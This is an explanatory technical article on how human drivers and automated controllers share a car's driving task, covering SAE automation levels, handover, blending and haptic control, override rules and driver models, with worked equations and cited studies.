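# Human Drivers and Automated Controllers in One Car: Shared Control, Handover, Trust and the Safety Models That Apply

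## What it means for a person and a controller to drive one car

Driving automation uses hardware and software to do part or all of the work of driving on a sustained basis. In most cars that have it, a person behind the wheel still has some of that work to do. The person and the controller, which is the software that turns sensor data into steering, throttle and brake commands, can divide the work in many ways. For example, the person may steer while the car keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, or the car may drive through a traffic jam while the person reads and waits for a signal to take back the wheel.

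Such cars are now common. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology says 70% of new passenger cars in the country this year can steer and control their speed at the same time (Xinhua, *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems*, 2026). Xinhua's *L2级组合驾驶辅助功能乘用车渗透率达70.5%* (唐, 2026), published later in July, put the share at 70.5%, and at 34.2% for navigation-assisted driving, in which the car also follows a route and changes lanes to do so. In the United States, MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, used data from nine carmakers and about 98 million cars of model years 2015 to 2023. It found that adaptive cruise control (which holds a set gap to the car ahead) and lane centring had each passed 50% market penetration. MITRE's finding does not show how many cars have both, and none of these figures measures how often drivers switch the equipment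 on.

### The driving task and its three layers

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that defines the levels of driving automation, divides driving into three kinds of effort, following the psychologist J. A. Michon. Strategic decisions cover whether, when and where to travel, and by which route. Tactical decisions concern manoeuvres in traffic, such as whether to overtake, when to change lanes and what speed suits the conditions. Operational decisions are split-second corrections to steering, throttle and brake that keep the car in its lane or avoid a sudden obstacle.

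The driving task, which SAE International calls the "dynamic driving task", covers only the tactical and operational layers. It includes steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, responding to what appears there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. It does not include choosing the destination, even when navigation software picks the route.

A person and a controller can split the driving task between layers as well as within one. When a driver flicks the indicator and the car carries out the lane change, the driver makes the tactical decision and the controller does the operational work. Decisions at different layers can also conflict. A driver who wants to take the next exit has a strategic reason to leave the lane, but a controller without that information will keep steering towards the lane's centre.

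### The feedback loop

Operational driving runs in a loop. Cameras, radar and other sensors detect the lane markings and measure the gap to the car ahead and the car's own speed. The controller computes a command from those measurements, and motors and brakes carry it out. The driver sees the car's movement through the windscreen, feels it through the seat and the steering wheel, and may add a command of their own. As the car moves, the sensors return new measurements, and the loop repeats many times a second.

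Because control runs in a loop, an error in one part can affect the others. A slightly wrong steering command, for example, changes what the sensors measure next. The driver and the controller also affect each other, since each one's output becomes part of the other's input. If the driver pulls the wheel left to avoid a pothole, lane-centring software detects the car drifting off centre and steers right. The driver feels this as resistance and may pull harder.

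### Hand-written and learned controllers

A hand-written control law is a formula that an engineer chose. A simple one for lane centring is

δ = −k₁y − k₂ψ

where δ is the steering angle, y the car's sideways distance from the lane centre, ψ the angle between the car's heading and the lane, and k₁ and k₂ two positive numbers that the engineer sets. On a straight road, with small angles and no tyre slip, y changes at the rate vψ and ψ at the rate vδ/L, where v is the speed and L the wheelbase. Putting the formula into those two relations gives

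y″ + (vk₂/L)y′ + (v²k₁/L)y = 0

which is the equation of a spring with a damper. The engineer can read the car's behaviour from it before anyone drives the car. With both numbers positive the car returns to the lane centre, and it does so without oscillating if k₂ is at least 2√(k₁L). The assumptions are just as easy to list, and each points to a way of failing: a wrong measurement of y where the paint has worn off, a slow steering motor, a wet bend where the tyres slip.

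A learned controller gets some or all of its behaviour from training on data or from trial and error. It may use a network with millions of adjustable numbers to turn a whole camera image into a steering angle. A training procedure adjusts those numbers until, for example, the network's commands are as close as possible on average to those of recorded human drivers, or until it scores highly in simulated driving. Many designs combine a learned part that finds the lane with a hand-written control law that steers along it.

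A learned controller's errors are harder to foresee because there is no short formula to inspect, and because training improves an average, which can hide errors in rare scenes. A network that judges 99.9% of images correctly, at 20 images a second, still misjudges one about every 50 seconds. Most of these errors have no effect, but they may cluster in one kind of scene, such as low sun on wet asphalt, and then several in a row affect the steering. A small error also takes the car off the line that the recorded drivers kept, into positions with few examples in the training data, where the next error is likely to be larger.

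Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology called current deep learning unsuitable for feedback loops in safety-critical uses such as assisted driving, contrasting "theoretical statistical accuracy" with "demonstrated fragility in practice". They wrote this in the abstract of a project that the US National Science Foundation funded from 2022 to 2025, posted on CPS-VO, a website for research on computer-controlled physical systems. Because the abstract was written to argue for the proposed work and gives no failure rates, it is better evidence of how control engineers saw the problem in 2022 than of how often today's cars err. Whatever the failure rate, the person in the car faces the same difficulty. The maker of a hand-written system can warn in the manual that it fails where the lane markings end, but the maker of a deep-learning system cannot list failure scenes it has not discovered.

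### Who must notice that something is wrong

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels. For the person in the driver's seat, the main difference between them is who has to notice when something goes wrong.

| Level | What the car does while the feature is on | Who must notice a problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing sustained; it may warn, or brake in an emergency | The driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | The driver |
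| 2 (assisted driving) | Steers and controls speed | The driver |
| 3 (conditional automation) | The whole driving task, within set limits | The system, for its own faults and limits; the person, for its takeover requests and for obvious faults in the car |
| 4 | The whole driving task, and its own fallback, within set limits | The system |
| 5 | The same, wherever a typically skilled driver could drive | The system |

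Automatic emergency braking and similar aids do not count towards a level of driving automation because they act only for a moment and leave the driver's job unchanged.

The step from Level 1 to Level 2 relieves the driver's hands and feet, but the step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most because it changes what the driver must do with their attention. A Level 2 system detects only some of the objects and events on the road, and the driver has to catch the rest. Often no alarm will sound, because the system can't warn the driver about a stopped lorry it has failed to detect. SAE International therefore expects the driver to supervise the system by watching the road and the system's behaviour, and correcting it without waiting for a signal.

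At Level 3 the person does not have to supervise the system but, as the fallback user, must be ready to take over when it issues a takeover request. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. SAE International calls this readiness "receptivity" and distinguishes it from monitoring, just as a person can hear a fire alarm without having watched it. Receptivity also covers faults that anyone in the seat would feel. The fallback user should react to the pull of the car if a front tyre bursts, even without a takeover request, but is not expected to notice if the glass falls out of a door mirror.

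Level 3 is still rare compared with Level 2. 唐 reported that the first Level 3 models in China began running on public roads, in designated areas, only this year. Navigation-assisted driving counts as assisted driving, so the driver must watch throughout, even though the car can seem to be doing everything. SAE International rejects in-between labels such as "Level 2.5" because they blur this division of duties between driver and car.

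The levels describe what the manufacturer intends the system and the person to do, but people may not behave as intended. A driver who stares at a phone while a Level 2 system is running is still the driver, and a fallback user who has fallen asleep is still the fallback user. Because the manufacturer assigns the level according to its intent, no one can establish the level by testing the car. The level also doesn't show whether a person can do what the manufacturer expects for an hour on an empty motorway.

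### Where the system works, and how it stops

Every feature from Level 1 to Level 4 has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its maker designed it for. One example in the SAE standard is a feature designed only for motorways in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks. All of these conditions must hold at once, so a dry motorway with clear lane markings is outside the domain once the traffic speeds up.

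At Levels 3 and 4, the system has to check that it is within its operational design domain and refuse to operate outside it. SAE International does not require this at Levels 1 and 2, so a driver may be able to leave a feature on where it was not designed to work, and has to know its limits from the manual or from experience. Technical difficulty depends on the domain as well as the level. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather faces a much harder problem.

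A controller can also reach its limits suddenly. SAE International describes a Level 3 car that can't detect the lane lines for a short stretch and uses its map and the car ahead instead. When it later can't detect the lines for a longer stretch, it issues a takeover request.

The minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. SAE International allows either a person or the system to bring the car to this state. A Level 4 system must always be able to do so by itself, but a Level 3 system may manage it only when there is a free hard shoulder, which is why it needs a fallback user. How the car should stop depends on the fault and the place. Connected Automated Driving's *minimal risk condition*, an entry in a European glossary, gives two examples. A motorway car with a minor sensor fault moves to the hard shoulder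 and switches on its hazard lights, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged laser scanner stops immediately.

A car stopped in a live motorway lane can satisfy the definition of a minimal risk condition, so the risk may be higher than "minimal" suggests. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a critique calling the term ambiguous. Standards bodies also disagree on how to classify what happens when a Level 3 car issues a takeover request, nobody responds, and the car stops in its lane. The March 2022 version of *Minimal risk condition*, from the British standards body BSI, lists an unanswered request among the reasons for a minimal risk condition. SAE International classifies the same stop as "failure mitigation", a separate vehicle function that falls outside its levels of driving automation.

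### Four roles on one motorway trip

A person can act together with the controller, supervise it, stand by as its fallback, or correct it so that it learns. SAE International calls the person a "driver" in either of the first two roles. Its scheme has no category for the last role because it classifies features by who is driving at the time, and these corrections affect how the controller behaves later.

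One car can offer features at several levels of automation, which the driver uses one after another. Suppose a woman joins the motorway in such a car with adaptive cruise control on. She steers while the controller regulates the gap to the vehicle ahead. Engineers call this shared control because both are acting on the driving task at once. When she presses the accelerator to get ahead of a slow lorry beside the slip road, she temporarily overrides the controller. In other forms of shared control, the driver and the controller both turn the steering wheel.

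On the open road she switches on lane centring as well. The car is now at Level 2 and she supervises. In a long bend the radar loses the vehicle in front, and her car starts to speed up towards it. The controller gives no warning because its measurements show a clear lane ahead. She sees the gap shrinking and brakes.

Traffic slows to walking pace, and the car offers a Level 3 feature for jams. The driver accepts, becoming the fallback user, and turns to her messages. Ten minutes later the car reaches a crash scene where police are waving vehicles across the lanes, a situation outside the feature's design domain. The car issues a takeover request and keeps driving for some seconds while she looks up, works out what is going on and takes the wheel. If she had not responded, the car might have stopped in its lane with the hazard lights on.

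After passing the crash, she returns to assisted driving. The controller passes lorries closer than she likes, and each time she steers a little further away. Most controllers would not adjust, but one built to learn from its driver would treat her corrections as data and begin to leave more room. The Georgia Tech project on CPS-VO aimed for such a system, which would estimate a driver's preferences from behaviour while a separate safety layer kept the car out of dangerous states. However, her corrections are poor evidence of her preferences. She may have moved over because the lorry felt too close, or only to see past it, and the steering data look the same in both cases. She is also still supervising the controller while she teaches it, so the roles can overlap.

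She sat behind the wheel for the whole hour. In the jam, her role allowed her to spend ten seconds reading a message, but a few kilometres further on, the same ten seconds would have left nobody watching the road.

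## Ways of dividing control between driver and controller

A car can follow only one steering angle and one acceleration at a time. If the driver and the controller can both give commands, the designers have to decide beforehand how to turn two commands into one. The main arrangements are traded control, haptic shared control, blended control and guardian control.

### The four forms

*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) traces the basic distinction to Sheridan and Verplank. In 1978 they contrasted sharing a task, where the person and the computer work on it at the same time, with trading it, where they take turns.

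In traded control, either the driver or the controller fully controls an input, such as the steering. The driver presses a button to hand steering to the controller and presses it again to take it back. A car can use traded control for one input and shared control for another. With adaptive cruise control on and a motor adding torque to the steering wheel, the driver trades control of speed and shares control of steering.

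In haptic (touch-based) shared control, the driver and the controller both apply torque to the same steering wheel. *Haptic shared control* (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011) defines it as an arrangement in which the human and the automation both exert forces on a control, and the position of that control remains the direct input to the vehicle. In a car, the two torques together determine the angle of the steering wheel, and the front tyres follow that angle.

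Blended control breaks that physical link. Software mixes the driver's wheel or pedal position with the controller's command and sends the result to the car. The front tyres can then point in a different direction from the one the driver has steered.

In guardian control, the driver drives and the controller stays inactive until it predicts a collision or another danger, as in automatic emergency braking. De Winter and colleagues count automatic emergency braking as traded control because the system briefly replaces the driver, but the controller starts the transfer and the driver may not want it. A milder version, the safety filter, changes the driver's command only as much as safety requires.

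Shared control, as de Winter and colleagues use the term, requires a person and a controller to act together on a task that either could, under the right conditions, do alone. A lane-departure buzzer does not qualify because it leaves all of the steering to the driver. The computers that stabilise certain military aircraft do not qualify either. They do something no pilot could do unaided, so the pilot and the computer have different tasks even though they act together.

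### Blending two commands

The usual blending law is a weighted average:

u = λ·u_driver + (1 − λ)·u_controller

Here u is the command that reaches the car, and λ is the driver's authority, which ranges from 0 (the controller has full control) to 1 (the driver has full control).

Designers can fix λ or let it vary. A simple rule for varying it might hold λ at 1 while a collision is more than four seconds away, then lower it steadily as that time shrinks, to 0 at one second. Other rules change λ with the driver's workload, the car's distance from its path, or the measured risk nearby. Any rule that depends on the driver's workload or attention needs a driver model to estimate it.

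The law has a serious flaw when there are two good answers with a bad one between them. Suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of the lane with room on both sides. The driver steers 3° left and the controller 3° right. Counting left as positive, equal blending gives

u = 0.5 × 3° + 0.5 × (−3°) = 0°

and the car drives straight into the obstacle. Either command alone would have missed it.

Choosing a different weight often does not help. In this case u = 3°(2λ − 1), so if the car needs at least 2° of steering to clear the obstacle, every λ between 1/6 and 5/6 ends in a collision. A λ that gradually shifts control from the driver to the controller as the car gets closer passes through that whole range. Averaging can also fail with speed. If the driver accelerates to clear a junction before a lorry arrives and the controller brakes to stop before the junction, the average can leave the car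 in the lorry's path.

Averaging the driver's and controller's commands is safe only when every command between the two is safe. This is usually true when the commands would place the car only a few centimetres apart in an empty lane. Around an obstacle, the average of passing left and passing right could steer the car into it, so the driver and controller have to settle on a side, which is a tactical decision, before their commands are blended.

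Zhou, Chai and colleagues tested fixed, equal blending with 32 drivers in a simulator in *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*. The automation failed partway through a drive, and the driver took back either full control or half of it (λ = 0.5). The car ahead braked at 9.8 m/s², either at the moment of the takeover request or one second later.

Blending was safer on average, judged by the shortest time to collision each driver reached. In the urgent version, 26 of the 32 drivers kept a clearly larger margin with blending than without it. But several drivers crashed during blended takeovers, and drivers generally braked later when they had help. The controller's half of the command may also have contributed to the crashes. It replayed an experienced driver's pedal and steering inputs from the closest matching moment of an ordinary, steady drive. If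 that drive included no emergency stop, a driver who braked fully would have got only about half the braking they asked for.

### Feeling the other's torque

Haptic shared control also produces a weighted average, but the driver's muscles set the weight. The controller's motor typically acts like a spring that pulls the steering wheel towards the angle the controller has computed, θ_c, with stiffness K_c. The driver's arms act roughly like another spring, pulling towards the angle the driver intends, θ_d, with stiffness K_d. Leaving aside friction and the tyres' tendency to straighten, the wheel settles where the two torques balance:

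θ = (K_d·θ_d + K_c·θ_c) / (K_d + K_c)

This is the blending law with λ = K_d/(K_d + K_c). Without pressing a button, a driver can gain authority by tensing both arms, which raises K_d, or give it up by relaxing them.

This arrangement can still fail at the obstacle, because the wheel again stays straight if both springs are equally stiff. But the driver immediately feels the wheel resist. The direction of the resistance shows which way the controller is steering, and its strength grows with the gap between the wheel's angle and the controller's. With blended control, the driver could turn the wheel 3° without resistance and would discover the conflict only when the car failed to turn.

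To reach the 2° that clears the obstacle, the driver must either hold the wheel five times as stiffly as the motor does, or match the motor's stiffness and steer towards 7° instead of 3°. Both take effort. The driver can also feel the pull to the right and let the wheel go that way.

Flemisch, Adams and colleagues (2003), in *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction*, proposed a horse and its rider as the model for cooperation between driver and controller. On a tight rein, the rider directs the horse closely. On a loose rein, the horse finds its own way along the path, and the rider can still feel through the reins what it is doing. Control shifts gradually between the two. The comparison is less helpful about mistakes, because a horse will usually refuse to run into a wall, while a controller that has failed to detect the wall will not stop for it.

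The main design decision is the stiffness of the controller's spring, which Abbink and colleagues call the level of haptic authority. They explain that a stiff spring keeps the car close to the controller's path but is hard to overpower when the controller is wrong, while a weak one is easy to overpower but gives little help. Most of the designers whose work they surveyed chose the stiffness by trial and error, often with good results. In one 2005 experiment by Griffiths and Gillespie, haptic help improved lane following by at least 30% and cut the demand on drivers' vision by about 29%.

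Some designers limit the controller's steering torque. *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020) used a motor that could produce 70 newton metres but limited its guidance to 5 so that a driver could always overrule it. On a steering wheel 38 cm across, 5 newton metres is a force at the rim equal to the weight of about 2.7 kg. A driver can easily overcome that for a moment, but resisting it through a long bend because the controller is steering along a different line would be tiring.

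Another remedy is to vary the controller's stiffness. *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms* (2020) simulates a controller that becomes less stiff as the driver stiffens, so the two do not have to steer against each other. This treats stiffness as a sign that the driver knows what to do, but a driver who grips the wheel in fright is also stiff.

Researchers disagree about how much haptic control improves on ordinary driving. De Winter and colleagues report that a 2011 review by de Winter and Dodou found only meagre performance benefits. Abbink replied that the main aim is to keep drivers involved so that they catch the automation's errors, not to improve performance. His claim concerns months of use, and in 2011 Abbink and colleagues conceded that there was little experimental evidence on long-term effects. After ten years of debate, de Winter, Petermeijer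 and Abbink agreed that traded control works better in simple surroundings and shared control in moderately complex ones.

### Steering as a game

Some researchers design the controller with game theory, treating the driver and controller as players who each choose commands to meet their own objective, with the result depending on both. *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (Wu, Zhao and Yu, 2025) describes two earlier designs for lane changes. One uses a Stackelberg game, in which the driver leads by choosing first and the controller responds. The controller supports the driver's intended path, which reduces the steering effort. The other design looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of commands such that neither player can do better by changing only its own. It also shifts authority between driver and controller as the risk around the car changes.

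An equilibrium need not be safe. Suppose the steering angle δ is the sum of a driver's part, u_d, and a controller's part, u_c. The driver is aiming for 3° left and the controller for 3° right, and each cost combines the distance from the target with the effort, weighted by r:

J_d = (δ − 3)² + r·u_d²

J_c = (δ + 3)² + r·u_c²

Minimising each player's cost over that player's own steering contribution gives u_d = 3/r, u_c = −3/r and δ = 0, so the car again goes straight into the obstacle. With r = 0.1, the driver contributes 30° to the left and the controller 30° to the right. A smaller penalty on effort therefore makes the two steer harder against each other without changing where the car goes. The Stackelberg design avoids this deadlock because its controller uses the driver's path as its target. It then depends on the controller estimating that path correctly and on the driver having picked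 a safe one.

### The Michigan fault experiment

*Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) compared three schemes for dividing control when either the driver or the controller missed something. In the University of Michigan study, eleven people, ten of them men, steered a simulated military vehicle at a constant 10 m/s along a winding track with ten obstacles on the centreline. Each obstacle appeared when the vehicle was 40 metres away, leaving about four seconds to avoid it.

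On each run, the researchers hid two of the ten obstacles from the driver ("human faults") and two others from the controller ("automation faults"). Both could detect the remaining six. No obstacle was hidden from both, so a perfect team would have hit none.

In the Autopilot scheme, which was traded control, the controller steered until the driver pressed a button on the wheel. In Active Safety, which was guardian control, the driver steered until the controller predicted a collision and turned the wheel, with the driver's hands still on it. In Haptic Shared Control, both applied torque throughout. The controller recalculated its path every 0.3 seconds from the current steering angle, so a driver who had begun to pass on the left influenced the next path. This was meant to reduce conflicts such as the one in the 3° example.

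Each person drove each scheme three times. The table gives the obstacles they hit.

| Scheme | Hidden from driver | Hidden from controller | Detectable by both | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 4 of 66 (6.1%) | 1 of 66 (1.5%) | 5 of 198 (2.5%) | 10 of 330 (3.0%) |
| Active Safety | 19 of 66 (28.8%) | 0 of 66 (0%) | 3 of 198 (1.5%) | 22 of 330 (6.7%) |
| Haptic Shared Control | 3 of 66 (4.5%) | 2 of 66 (3.0%) | 1 of 198 (0.5%) | 6 of 330 (1.8%) |

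Driving alone, the drivers and the controller each hit every obstacle hidden from them, 20% of the total, and no others. All three schemes therefore caught most faults. They also caused a few collisions (nine in 594) with obstacles that both the driver and the controller could detect and that neither had hit alone.

Active Safety did poorly when the driver could not see the obstacle. The controller turned the wheel correctly, but drivers saw an empty road and often resisted the turn. Active Safety's higher number of hits was the only significant difference between schemes on that measure. Haptic Shared Control had six hits and Autopilot had ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

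Bhardwaj and colleagues nevertheless concluded that Haptic Shared Control gave the best overall performance, partly because of how cleanly the vehicle passed the obstacles it missed. Autopilot did poorly on this measure when the controller had the fault, because drivers were slow to realise that the controller would not react and then had to press the button. On average, the vehicle under Autopilot was one metre off the centreline only 8.3 metres (0.83 seconds) before the obstacle, compared with 9.7 metres under Haptic Shared Control and 11 metres under Active Safety. It also swung wider. Judged by collisions, Autopilot coped with automation faults, with one collision in 66, but it left less room for error.

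These drivers knew that faults were coming, and one of the two parties missed four obstacles in every ten. A person supervising a real car may wait weeks for a serious fault, and the experiment did not test attention for that long. The stiffness settings also mattered, because Haptic Shared Control used the same motor settings as Autopilot, and Bhardwaj and colleagues suspected that these gave the controller more authority than the driver. Active Safety was weak partly because of the hardware, since a car with no mechanical link between steering wheel and tyres could have swerved even if the driver had not let go.

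### Sharing speed during a lane change

Wu and colleagues applied shared control to the accelerator and brake during a lane change. The car has to merge between a leader and a follower, and the timing depends on the gaps. They add the commands instead of averaging them:

u = u_driver + u_controller

where u is the car's acceleration. The driver's command always gets through at full strength, but the controller can cancel it by adding an equal command of the opposite sign.

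This work simulates the driver with a formula that has two modes. In the low-difficulty mode, the driver responds more to their desired speed, and in the high-difficulty mode, more to the difference in speed from the car ahead. The driver switches modes at random, at rates that Wu and colleagues estimated from recorded lane changes on a Californian motorway. The controller must work despite errors in its estimate of the current mode.

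They measure success by γ, the ratio of the size of the follower's speed disturbance to the leader's. When γ is above 1, a moment of braking grows as it passes back through traffic. In 100 simulated runs, γ averaged 1.59 with the driver alone and 0.86 with shared control. In the run they show in detail, the lane change took 4.59 seconds instead of 7.51.

However, the controller supplied much of the effort and often pushed against the driver. Wu and colleagues built a second version that penalises the controller's effort with a weight β. Raising β from 0.5 to 5 cut the controller's share of the total effort from about 75% to below 43%. The change took longer as β rose. It took about 6 seconds at β = 2, and at the highest values it might not finish within the 20 seconds simulated. Wu and colleagues judged values of 2 to 3 the best compromise.

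The second version finished sooner than recorded cars under Level 2 automation, which trades control instead of sharing it. It took 5.90 seconds instead of 7.17 in one case and 6.26 instead of 9.27 in the other. However, the follower's disturbance was larger in both cases, with γ at 0.93 instead of 0.86 in the first and 0.94 instead of 0.65 in the second. In a separate test on a recorded lane change, the assistance lowered γ only from 2.28 to 2.02, so the braking wave still grew.

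No person drove in any of these tests, and the formula used in place of a driver does not change its behavior when the controller helps, as real drivers do. The later braking in Zhou and colleagues' simulator shows this effect. Wu and colleagues say their design preserves the driver's authority, but in the tests with recorded traffic the controller supplied 51% to 60% of the effort. The driver's commands got through but made up less than half of the total, which is limited authority in any ordinary sense. The results are better evidence that a controller can cope with a changeable driver than that the driver would feel in charge.

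### Whether the driver must always be able to override

Many designers assume that the driver must always be able to overrule the controller. Abbink and colleagues list this requirement first among their four guidelines for automation, and haptic control meets it as long as the driver can overpower the motor. Automatic emergency braking, already available in cars on sale, is an exception.

A driver can override an automated controller by pressing the accelerator, as happened before a fatal crash in Texas. On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 went straight on where a residential street ended at a junction in Katy, near Houston, and hit a house, killing a person inside. The driver told police that he had passed out while using Autopilot, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Passenger Vehicle Collision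 with Residence* (2026) states that he had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Tesla classes as Level 2, rather than Autopilot. Data from the car showed that he overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was doing more than 70 mph when it crashed, and the limit was 30 mph.

Tesla's head of artificial intelligence, Ashok Elluswamy, had already given much the same account on social media, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June. The Associated Press story in Fortune (2026) took the NTSB's finding to suggest that the software was not to blame, while The Next Web said that the NTSB had found the driver at fault. The NTSB's preliminary page does not find the driver at fault, and investigators are still determining the probable cause. The page also does not explain why the pedal went down. The pedal reading could be the same for a driver in a hurry, a driver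 who mistook the accelerator for the brake, or an unconscious driver whose foot was resting heavily on the pedal.

An absolute right to override is meant to protect the driver's judgement, but the car detects only a foot or a hand, and a driver may press the pedal fully without exercising any judgement. Alert drivers can also be wrong, as were those in the Michigan experiment who resisted the car's correct swerve.

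However, a controller cannot correct for what it has failed to detect. In the same experiment, drivers who could intervene avoided nearly all the obstacles hidden from the controller. It is also hard to justify holding a Level 2 driver responsible for a car that they cannot stop. Drivers also seem to want the power to intervene. In a 2016 survey of 1,000 people, cited by Bhardwaj and colleagues, most did not wish to give up control completely.

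Which argument wins depends on how often the driver is right *when the two disagree*, and on what each mistake costs. Let p be the chance that the driver is right in such a moment, H_obey the harm from obeying a driver who is wrong, and H_refuse the harm from refusing a driver who is right. The driver should have the final say if

p × H_refuse > (1 − p) × H_obey

The case for giving the driver the final say is strong for braking but weaker for accelerating. If a driver brakes for a stopped lorry that the controller has missed, refusing could kill them. Obeying a mistaken brake usually loses only a few seconds, though it can cause a rear-end collision. If a driver floors the accelerator on a 30 mph residential street, the driver is probably making a mistake, and obeying may kill someone, while refusing will usually only cause delay.

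Limiting acceleration is also simpler for the controller than swerving, because it requires the speed limit and the pedal position but not recognition of every obstacle. De Winter and colleagues describe intelligent speed adaptation, which can limit engine power to keep the car below a safe or permitted speed. The objection is that maps contain errors and that a driver sometimes has to accelerate hard, for example to get off a railway crossing. A designer could let the driver override the limit with a second deliberate action, such as releasing the pedal and pressing it again. An unconscious driver could not do that, but a driver who has confused the accelerator with the brake might.

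Control of steering is harder to divide, because making a wrong swerve and blocking a necessary one can both be fatal. With a mechanical steering column, the stronger of the driver's arms and the motor controls the steering. If the steering wheel is connected only by wire, the designers have to choose in advance whose command the software will follow.

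## Models of the human driver

Designers need some idea of what a driver will do before they can decide how closely the car should follow the driver's inputs. A driver model uses what the driver can see or feel, such as a bend, a shrinking gap or a pull on the steering wheel, to predict what the driver will notice, decide or do.

### What the models are for

Shared control requires moment-to-moment predictions of what the driver will do. For example, a haptic controller can support a swerve only if it has an estimate of the steering angle the driver is aiming for.

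Engineers also use driver models in simulation, to stand in for the human driver, as Wu and colleagues did, or to drive the other cars. Road tests alone would take too long. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) cites a calculation, based on German fatal crashes, that an automated car would have to cover 6.62 billion kilometres to show, at the 5% significance level, that it was about twice as safe as cars with human drivers.

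A driver model can also be used to infer the car's situation from the driver's actions. If the model predicts how a driver steers when the car is too far left, then steering that way is evidence that the car is too far left. The same reasoning can estimate what a driver wants.

Some driver models predict what people do, while others set a standard for driving. If people often look away from the road for two seconds, an accurate predictive model must reproduce those glances, but a regulator would not want an automated car to copy them. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish reference drivers, which represent a careful and competent person, from models of ordinary drivers. They recommend basing reference drivers on data from skilled drivers in critical situations. The models below are all predictive.

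### Steering by two points

Salvucci and Gray (2004), in *A two-point visual control model of steering*, model a driver who steers by the direction of two points on the road. The driver uses a near point, in the centre of the lane just ahead of the car, to judge whether the car is centred, and a far point to anticipate the road ahead. The far point can be the vanishing point of a straight road, the point where the driver's line of sight touches the inside edge of a bend, or the car in front.

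Salvucci, in *Modeling Driver Behavior in a Cognitive Architecture* (2006), writes the steering law as

Δφ = k_far·Δθ_far + k_near·Δθ_near + k_I·θ_near·Δt

Here Δφ is the change in steering-wheel angle, θ_far and θ_near are the directions of the two points relative to straight ahead, and Δt is the time since the last correction. The first two terms resist any movement of the points across the driver's view. The third turns the wheel for as long as the near point is off to one side.

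Take a car at 25 m/s on a straight road, 30 cm to the right of the lane centre and drifting right at 0.2 m/s. Salvucci puts the near point 10 metres ahead and the far point at most two seconds ahead, which is 50 metres here. Over the last 0.15 seconds the near point has moved from 0.0350 to 0.0380 radians left of straight ahead, and the far point from 0.0134 to 0.0140. With Salvucci's gains of 16, 4 and 3,

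Δφ = 16 × 0.0006 + 4 × 0.003 + 3 × 0.038 × 0.15 = 0.0387 radians

so the driver turns the steering wheel about 2.2° to the left. The third term supplies nearly half of that. Once the car starts to move back, the first two terms change sign and ease the wheel straight again, which keeps the car from overshooting.

The same law can also describe a lane change, in which the driver starts using the near and far points of the other lane. In lanes 3.6 metres wide, the near point then jumps to about 20° to the side, and the third term alone would turn the wheel about 9° every 0.15 seconds. Salvucci caps the near angle in that term at 0.07 radians, which reduces the turn to 1.8°.

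Salvucci and Gray's law also accounts for how drivers correct a drift and how they take a bend with part of the road hidden. Its inputs are things a driver can plausibly see, unlike the exact heading angle that some older control models require. But the far point can jump when a bend or another car comes into view. *Predicting Lane Keeping Behavior of Visually Distracted Drivers Using Inverse Suboptimal Control* (2016) uses a modified law because such jumps made the original less stable in its calculations. Salvucci's gains are also constants suited to motorway speeds. The law cannot represent a driver who leaves the lane centre on purpose, for instance to keep away from a lorry.

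### Following and braking

Car-following models predict speed. One of the best known is the Intelligent Driver Model, which Treiber and colleagues published in 2000. It gives the driver's acceleration as

dv/dt = a·[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

s* = s₀ + vT + v·Δv / (2√(ab))

where v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, s the gap to the car ahead and Δv the speed at which that gap is closing. The desired gap, s*, combines a minimum distance s₀, a time gap T and an extra margin for closing in. The constants a and b are the driver's usual maximum acceleration and comfortable braking.

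Suppose a driver is travelling at 25 m/s, 60 metres behind another car, with v₀ = 35 m/s, s₀ = 2 metres, T = 1.5 seconds, a = 1 m/s² and b = 2.25 m/s². If the car ahead is also travelling at 25 m/s, the desired gap is 39.5 metres and the driver accelerates at 0.3 m/s². If the car ahead is travelling at 20 m/s, the desired gap grows to 81 metres and the driver brakes at 1.1 m/s².

Engineers can calibrate the constants on recorded traffic, and Wang and colleagues report that calibrated car-following models reproduce realistic traffic flow statistically. The Intelligent Driver Model is less realistic as a model of one person. In its basic form it responds at once to every change in the gap, with no lapses in attention, so it behaves rather like adaptive cruise control. When a car's adaptive cruise control is on, the system keeps the gap, and the useful prediction is when the driver will decide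 that it is failing to do so.

Evidence-accumulation models address that kind of decision. They assume that signs of danger add up over time and that the driver brakes when the total reaches a threshold. One such sign is looming, the growth of the car ahead in the driver's view. At a steady closing speed, its relative rate of growth is roughly one divided by the time to collision. Leaving out the random noise that these models normally include, the driver brakes when

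∫ g/(τ₀ − t) dt = g·ln(τ₀/(τ₀ − t)) = A

where τ₀ is the time to collision when the driver starts looking, g is the driver's sensitivity and A is the threshold.

With g = 1 and A = 0.5, a driver who starts with six seconds to spare brakes after 2.4 seconds, and the same driver with three seconds to spare brakes after 1.2. A model with a fixed reaction time would predict the same delay in both cases. If the driver expects the car to brake by itself and so needs twice as much evidence (A = 1), then with six seconds to spare and the same eyesight and road, the driver brakes after 3.8 seconds and has only 2.2 left.

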